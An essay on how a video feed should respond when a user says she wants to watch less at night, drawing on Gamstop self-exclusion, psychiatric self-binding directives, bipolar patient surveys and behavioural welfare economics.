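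### How gamblers exclude themselves

Gamstop is Britain's free national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling. A person who wants to stop gambling gives her details on its website and chooses a minimum term. According to Gamstop's *History*, the identity check takes a few minutes. The exclusion starts within 24 hours and covers all licensed gambling websites and apps. Gamstop's *Can I self exclude for more than five years* lists the terms as six months, one year, five years and, since December 2024, five years with automatic renewal.

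She cannot withdraw during the minimum term. Even when it ends, the exclusion continues for another seven years unless she asks Gamstop to remove it. To do that, she has to sign in, get a code and telephone between 10am and 8pm, according to Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it*. The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling companies, recommends in its code of practice, *Self-exclusion*, that customers who ask to return wait one more day. The Commission wants the customer to have thought about returning, but it does not require anyone to judge whether she is fit to gamble again.

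Automatic renewal is stricter. Under Gamstop's *Privacy Policy*, a user can switch it off only in the last six months of a five-year term. Someone who changes her mind a week after a renewal therefore has to wait almost five years to gamble on a licensed site.

Joining is much easier than leaving. Under the Commission's code, a customer who decides to exclude herself should be able to do so immediately, with no cooling-off period, and nobody checks whether she is calm. In Gamstop (2024), the most common reasons for registering were to stop gambling online altogether (55%), to regain control over one's life (55%) and to spend less on gambling (51%). During the 2026 World Cup, registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. The scheme holds a man who registers on Monday morning to his decision, whether he is judging his weekend's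 gambling clearly or feeling remorse that would have faded by Thursday.

This can still be a sensible rule. A week's delay before joining could cost a gambler her rent, while a hasty registration only keeps her from some legal online gambling. The argument depends on her losing little by being shut out, so it would be much weaker for a messaging app she used to keep in touch with her family.

Sweden's national scheme, Spelpaus, offers terms of one, three, six or twelve months. They end automatically, according to *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*. A Swede who does nothing when her term ends can gamble again, while a Briton who does nothing stays excluded, even though neither has said anything new about what she wants.

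### Breaches and outcomes

The polling company Ipsos evaluated Gamstop in 2024. Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results* (2024) reports that about three in four of the users surveyed no longer gambled online and 48% no longer gambled at all. But the Gamstop Group says the survey went to 175,000 users and only 4,651 answered, which is under 3%. People whose lives have improved may be more willing to reply. The figures also have no comparison group, and people tend to register when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have cut down anyway.

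The Swedish results look worse. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. Of the 135 who had used Spelpaus, 49% said they had gambled during their exclusion, compared with 38% in a similar survey in 2020. Online casinos were the most common choice, often because the scheme doesn't cover foreign sites.

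This survey probably errs in the opposite direction from the British one. It included only people who had gambled in the past year, so it left out those who had excluded themselves and then stopped for good. It also counted every kind of gambling, including buying lottery tickets from a grocery shop, which Spelpaus does not cover, so some people it counted as gambling during their exclusion may not have got round the scheme.

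Longer studies also find many lapses. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites research by Nelson and colleagues on people who had agreed to lifetime bans. After six years on average, only 13% had not gambled since enrolling. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that in a scheme covering several venues, about a third of people gambled at a venue they had excluded themselves from. Others stayed away mainly for fear of embarrassment, which does not deter someone looking for an unlicensed casino on her phone.

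A case in the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* casts doubt on treating a breach of self-exclusion as proof that the person wanted to gamble after all, as a revealed-preference learner would. "Harriet", aged 50, registered with Gamstop with her daughter's help. Two months before her term ended, she searched for sites that would still accept her, and said she didn't care whom she gambled with as long as she could play slots. Later she was angry with the sites, which kept calling and emailing her, and felt that they took advantage of people who had excluded themselves.

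Some of her anger was about glitches and winnings she had trouble withdrawing, so it was not purely a judgment on her own gambling. But she behaved as we would expect Frankfurt's unwilling addict to, and a learner that counted her search as a change of mind would recommend more casinos to her. Some unlicensed companies do almost the same thing by advertising themselves to self-excluded gamblers as "not on GAMSTOP".

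Credit Connect also reports that many users found Gamstop didn't remove the urge to gamble. Self-exclusion mainly helps people avoid acting on the desire. A person who wants to be rid of the desire itself may need something else, although one man told Ipsos that he no longer felt the urge.

### Consenting in advance to treatment

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas to be released. Psychiatry has a similar arrangement called a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive. While a patient is well, she describes how an episode of her illness begins and consents to treatment that she expects to refuse during one. When an episode begins, her clinicians may admit or treat her over her objection.

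A patient can usually write an ordinary advance directive alone. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she and a member of her treatment team both sign a self-binding directive, and that she cannot revoke it in the circumstances she wrote it for. She can change it once she has recovered.

The Netherlands is one of the few countries that regulate these directives. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, sets out the requirements:

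- The patient must be at least 16 and have mental capacity, meaning that she is able to make the decision. An independent physician has to confirm this.
- She writes the directive in consultation with the professional who treats her.
- It describes the circumstances in which clinicians must treat her and the treatment they should give.
- It states the longest time that involuntary treatment may last and the conditions for stopping it earlier.

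Even once a doctor thinks she is ill, the directive takes effect only after a separate legal authorisation procedure, which can take more than four weeks. By then a manic patient may have spent her savings or lost her job, which may be what she wrote the directive to prevent. An interview study of Dutch patients and professionals, also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, notes that few people have completed directives since the rules began in 2008, and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one.

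Dutch law also treats calm requests for care differently from calm refusals. A patient can ask in advance for compulsory care. But according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, doctors may still give her a drug she refused in writing while well if she poses a risk of serious harm and meets the other legal criteria for involuntary treatment. Whether the law gives priority to her calm wishes therefore depends partly on how dangerous it would be to follow them.

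### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Participants read that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, and then said whether they agreed. Of 932 participants with a bipolar diagnosis, 77% thought it was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against.

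The paper focuses on the 565 people who also explained their answers, 82% of whom were in favour. That figure is higher partly because neutral people were much less likely to give a reason. Among these supporters, 89% said that their thinking became distorted during an episode. One said they wanted to die only when depressed. Another, who already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, said, "It gives back the power to me."

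Many supporters knew from experience what compulsion involves. Of those who gave reasons, 36% had been detained under mental health law at least once, compared with 25% of the people who rejected the idea.

Of the 65 opponents, 26 said that what a person thinks during an episode can be valid. One enjoys mania and gets important things done while manic. This person does far more damage when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both states. The same number said that directives were disrespectful or violated a person's rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Practical objections were the most common, and some supporters shared them. For example, a directive may be out of date by the time anyone uses it, and one opponent worried about controlling relatives.

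Gergel and colleagues conclude that mental health services should make room for self-binding directives. Their survey supports offering them, but it can't show that most people with bipolar disorder would want one. Only 5.6% of the mailing list, including carers, completed the questionnaire, and the wording of the question may have encouraged agreement. The participants were also presumably well enough to fill it in. If the dispute is over whether the well self may bind the ill one, a survey that mostly reaches people when they are well overrepresents the well self's view. One supporter said their views had been "very different at the time" they were last detained.

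### Choices in the design

Designers would need to settle the same details for the woman's feed as for these schemes. British rules on spending limits are the closest model for a gentler version. Under the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation*, when a gambler lowers her own limit, the change must take effect immediately. An increase must wait at least 24 hours, and she must then confirm that she still wants it.

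| | Gamstop | British gambling limits | Dutch self-binding directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts it** | The gambler | The gambler | The patient, with her clinician |
| **What it covers** | All licensed online gambling | Spending above her limit | The treatments and circumstances she lists |
| **How long it lasts** | At least six months, one year or five years | Until she changes it | Up to the maximum she sets for treatment |
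| **How it ends** | A phone call after the term | A day's wait and a confirmation | Her conditions for stopping, or the maximum |
| **Who judges** | Nobody | Nobody | A physician checks capacity, and a judge authorises compulsory care |

It matters who starts an exclusion, because an offer to help can be hard to distinguish from pressure. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* explains that gambling venues in some countries can exclude a person because of her losses or her relatives' concerns. Gamstop is meant for volunteers, but some respondents to its evaluation had registered someone else using that person's details. If a feed let the woman's sister set her lock, it would learn the sister's preferences from that lock.

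A more specific commitment is less likely to go beyond what the person wanted. Somebody who registers with Gamstop to spend less money loses access to all licensed online gambling, even though a spending limit would have matched her aim better. But someone who writes a detailed directive has to foresee the situations it will apply to. If she asks for no short videos after ten, she may not have considered that her sister might send her one from hospital.

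A short self-exclusion may end too early, while a long one can bind a person who has changed. The Gambling Commission thinks people generally need at least six months to deal with a gambling problem, but it also requires companies to offer shorter breaks of a day, a week or a month. No single default would suit everyone. Gamstop (2026) reports that more than half of the 614,738 people registered in mid-2026 had chosen the five-year term, while 38% of its younger users chose six months.

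Some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted the delay before release to be longer than 24 hours. The Commission replied that a much longer delay might lead customers to avoid setting limits or to remove them altogether. Respondents also pointed out that a gambler could get round the delay by adding a new limit for a different period, such as a weekly one in place of a daily one. The Commission now applies the same delay to that kind of change.

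A rule that lets people restrict themselves immediately but makes them wait to undo the restriction only makes sense if restriction is the safer direction. That is a reasonable assumption for gambling. But a meal-planning app with the same rule for calories would let a woman with anorexia lower her limit at once, then make her wait a day to raise it. Designers have to decide which mistake is worse before choosing which change to delay.

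A machine can easily judge whether it is after ten o'clock, but not whether a person is thinking clearly. Gamstop avoids the second question by making the exclusion depend only on dates. Self-binding directives can't avoid it, because the patient consents in advance to treatment during a particular state of mind. Some proposals would let clinicians act while the patient still has capacity, or would use risk as the trigger instead. A feed that released its lock whenever the woman seemed "rational" would have to make a psychiatrist's judgment using only her taps on the screen.

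### Overriding the choice or the complaint

Paternalism means overriding what a person chooses or says for her own good, and it is a risk whether the feed follows her choices or her statements. If the feed blocks a video at ten o'clock because of what she said at breakfast, it overrides her choice. She may have agreed to this, as Gamstop's users do, but not if the feed inferred a repudiation from one tired remark and locked the app without asking her.

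Leaving the woman's feed alone can also override her judgment about her own life, as much as locking the app would. A designer may say that leaving it alone respects her choice, because people's behaviour shows what they really want. But he has then decided for her that what she said was only guilt.

Designers are more likely to hear about a feed that restricts too much than one that restricts too little. Suppose a user says she wants to watch fewer videos. If the feed wrongly blocks a video, she will complain that night or delete the app. If it wrongly ignores her request, she will watch for two hours and the platform will count that as engagement. A designer who adjusts the feed based on complaints and engagement will therefore correct excessive restrictions quickly but may never notice when the feed should have restricted more.

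The Gambling Commission's code helps limit this second mistake. When a self-exclusion term ends, companies should not send the person marketing until she asks for it or agrees to it. They may not treat the end of her term as a sign that she wants to gamble again.

### Is there a rational person inside?

Economists have had a similar argument about which choices count. Traditional welfare economics takes people's choices as the measure of what is good for them, but people often choose differently in different settings. In the 2000s, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed keeping this measure but discarding choices people make when their decision-making malfunctions. In their model of addiction, a cue such as seeing a familiar bar can put an addict into a "hot" state, in which he takes the drug regardless of his preferences.

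Among the choices that remain, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. Suppose that at breakfast the woman chooses a night without videos, but at ten she chooses videos. Because her choices conflict, this rule can't determine which option is better for her unless someone can show that one choice came from a malfunction, such as a failure of attention, memory or forecasting.

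Her regret alone wouldn't show that. Better evidence would be that autoplay started the next clip before she noticed the last one had ended, or that she thinks twenty minutes have passed when ninety have. The test could also count against her breakfast choice, if she regularly forgets by morning how lonely the evenings are.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a different standard in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, and Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (2017) distinguishes three cases. Some people already have clear preferences, and a nudge helps them get what they want. Others have a self-control problem, and a nudge helps them overcome it. Some would be content with either outcome, or would form their preferences only after the nudge.

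The woman could fit any of these. If she wants to sleep and can't find the setting that turns off autoplay, a clearer menu is enough. If she finds it and still can't stop, a pause at ten might help. And if she would later happily accept either kind of evening, her later judgment would approve whatever the feed had done.

The economist Robert Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their standard. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sugden discusses Thomas, a patient who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor steers him. Sunstein relies on how Thomas judges things afterwards, but by that measure, steering him either way makes him better off. The other interpretation appeals to latent preferences that supposedly lie beneath Thomas's actual choices. Sugden thinks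 these have no basis in psychology.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make this criticism of behavioural welfare economics as a whole. They say it treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. This assumes that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no reason to believe in such an agent. The woman might reason perfectly at both times and still find the videos more appealing at night, because being tired changes what she enjoys without making her reasoning worse.

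*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a reply that doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes reasoning correctly from having attitudes that fit together, and argues that purified preferences can rest on the second. The woman's attitudes clearly don't fit together. But she could make them consistent either by losing her taste for the videos or by no longer minding it, so requiring consistency doesn't settle which change the feed should encourage.

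The criticism is strongest against a learner that works out what she would want if she were rational and serves that instead. It counts less against one that follows a lock she set herself, because she stated her repudiation out loud. Infante and colleagues would rather help people do what they choose than satisfy purified preferences, and offering her a lock does that. The disagreement returns at ten o'clock, because by then she has chosen both the lock and the video.

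The objection also applies to designers who trust behaviour. Someone who claims that the woman "really" loves her videos and only feels guilty also assumes an inner agent, one who watches clips without shame. There is no more evidence for this agent than for the one who reads novels.

### Five responses to the woman

The feed can compare what would happen under each option if it is wrong about her, so it doesn't have to identify her true self before acting.

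| Response | If she values the videos | If she would be better off without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | She loses nothing | She keeps losing sleep, and the habit may strengthen |
| **Ask again at a calm hour** | She spends a minute answering | She waits another day for help |
| **Pause at ten, with one tap to continue** | She taps once a night | She taps through it on the nights she most wants to stop |
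| **A limit she sets, with a day's wait to lift it** | She may lose an evening | She may lift it the day before, or use another app |
| **A hard block for six months** | She loses about 180 evenings | She may move to an app that knows nothing of her complaint |

Doing nothing is harmless only if there is good reason to think she is content. It should not be the default when there is doubt, because the feed influences her every time it picks the next clip.

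The feed can easily ask her at breakfast, and her answer can help clarify what she meant. Asking once or twice is enough, and the question could mention both her wish and her habit: "You usually want to stop at ten, and you usually carry on. What would you like me to do?"

A pause with a button to continue suits a learner that is still unsure, because a gentle measure needs less evidence than a strict one. But someone with a craving can easily tap through it. If the user taps "continue" twenty nights in a row, she may have decided that she likes her evenings as they are, or the pause may be too weak. The taps fit either explanation, so they are a reason to ask her again in the daytime rather than to remove the pause or replace it with a lock.

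A limit that can be lifted only after a delay is stronger, but the timing matters. Suppose that at ten on Tuesday night the woman asks the feed to lift her limit. A 24-hour delay ends at ten on Wednesday night, when the craving has returned, so she would confirm her request in the same state in which she made it. It would be better to ask her to confirm on Wednesday between, say, eight in the morning and eight in the evening. Gamstop's telephone hours have a similar effect, because nobody can end an exclusion at midnight. If she confirms at lunchtime, the feed lifts the limit that night, so it stays in place for one evening after she changes her mind.

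This option also reduces the chance of misreading her, because she sets the limit herself. The feed can suggest a limit, but it should explain the delay first, as gambling companies should explain self-exclusion before a customer agrees to it.

A hard block makes sense for some gamblers because they can lose thousands of pounds in one bad night, whereas the woman loses some sleep after an evening of videos. If she had lifted every limit for a year and asked for something she couldn't undo, a block might be worth offering, preferably for a month at first. The feed should not impose one based on its own inference, even when its confidence is high. An independent physician and a judge check the decisions of a Dutch patient's clinicians, whereas the feed would write the directive, decide when it applied and enforce it.

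Requiring the user's consent also has a drawback, because some people who badly want to stop will never set a limit, out of shame or because they have given up hope. Harriet might not have registered without her daughter. The feed can make setting a limit easier by offering to draft the terms. It might propose that the user see no short videos after ten on work nights until the end of March, except those her sister sends, and that she can cancel with a day's notice. She can cross out any terms she doesn't agree with.
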